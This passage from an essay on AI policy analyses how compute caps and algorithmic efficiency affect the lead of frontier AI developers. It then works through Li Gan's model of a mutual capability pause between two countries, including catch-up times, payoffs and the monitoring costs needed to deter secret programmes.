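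For comparison, training compute for the largest models has been growing about 5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If A also tripled each year, effective compute would grow 15 times a year, and a leader would have 3.9 times the effective compute of a follower six months behind in both. A cap would therefore narrow the gap if followers could copy as quickly as before.

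The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long models trained before the cap would stay ahead. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times what a cap of 10²⁴ would allow. If efficiency tripled each year, a leader would need about four years to match such a model with a new run under the cap, and a follower who copied after six months would need about four and a half. If efficiency only doubled, the leader would need nearly seven years. The old model's advantage would therefore fade, although its owner could prolong it through post-training.

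The formula leaves out inference compute and the number of experiments, both of which favour the leader. It also assumes that an efficiency gain is equally useful at every size, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this.

### Li Gan's model of a pause

A follower may also find it harder to copy as it gets closer to the leader, because there is less left to learn. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of two countries. The economist gives the follower two sources of progress:

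follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap to the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both figures are assumptions that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From them the model infers that copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, a figure nobody has measured directly. A leader that paused alone could then stay ahead for about a year.

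A training cap is closer to the case where the leader slows down than to the case where it stops, because the leader can still advance through the routes that remain open. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ. If v is greater than a, the speed of the follower's own research, the gap never closes, however well the follower copies. In the main example, the leader needs only about 13 per cent of its full speed to stay ahead.

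Gan then considers a mutual pause of up to 36 months, in which both countries stop capability research but continue safety research. This is much stricter than a cap on training runs. Each country's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, so the later a secret programme started, the faster it could catch up.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme by the follower would need to catch up | Both countries willing to pay for enough monitoring |
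|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | no |

The last column depends on what each country thinks it would gain. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of discovery before the follower catches up is at least 32 per cent, because its average payoff is then no higher than that of cooperation. The less time there is to discover a secret programme, the more monitoring the countries need to reach 32 per cent. But monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, which is what it gains by avoiding a race. At the assumed price, that covers enough monitoring only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months.

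The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A verified promise by both sides to do equal safety research would extend the agreement in the main example to month 25.5. Gan acknowledges that some of the values behind the payoffs are not based on evidence.

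The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet in one of Gan's simulations, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, even though the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from a secret programme than the main example assumes.

A mutual pause would be harder to sustain if the follower had as much computing power as the leader. The follower would still start six months behind, but it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the two countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the assumed price, they would not agree to pause at all. Halving the rate at which the follower copies would lengthen the original 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity would lengthen them to 13.3.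 In this model, measures that hold the follower back also make a pause easier to sustain, so the leader has a security reason to preserve the gap.
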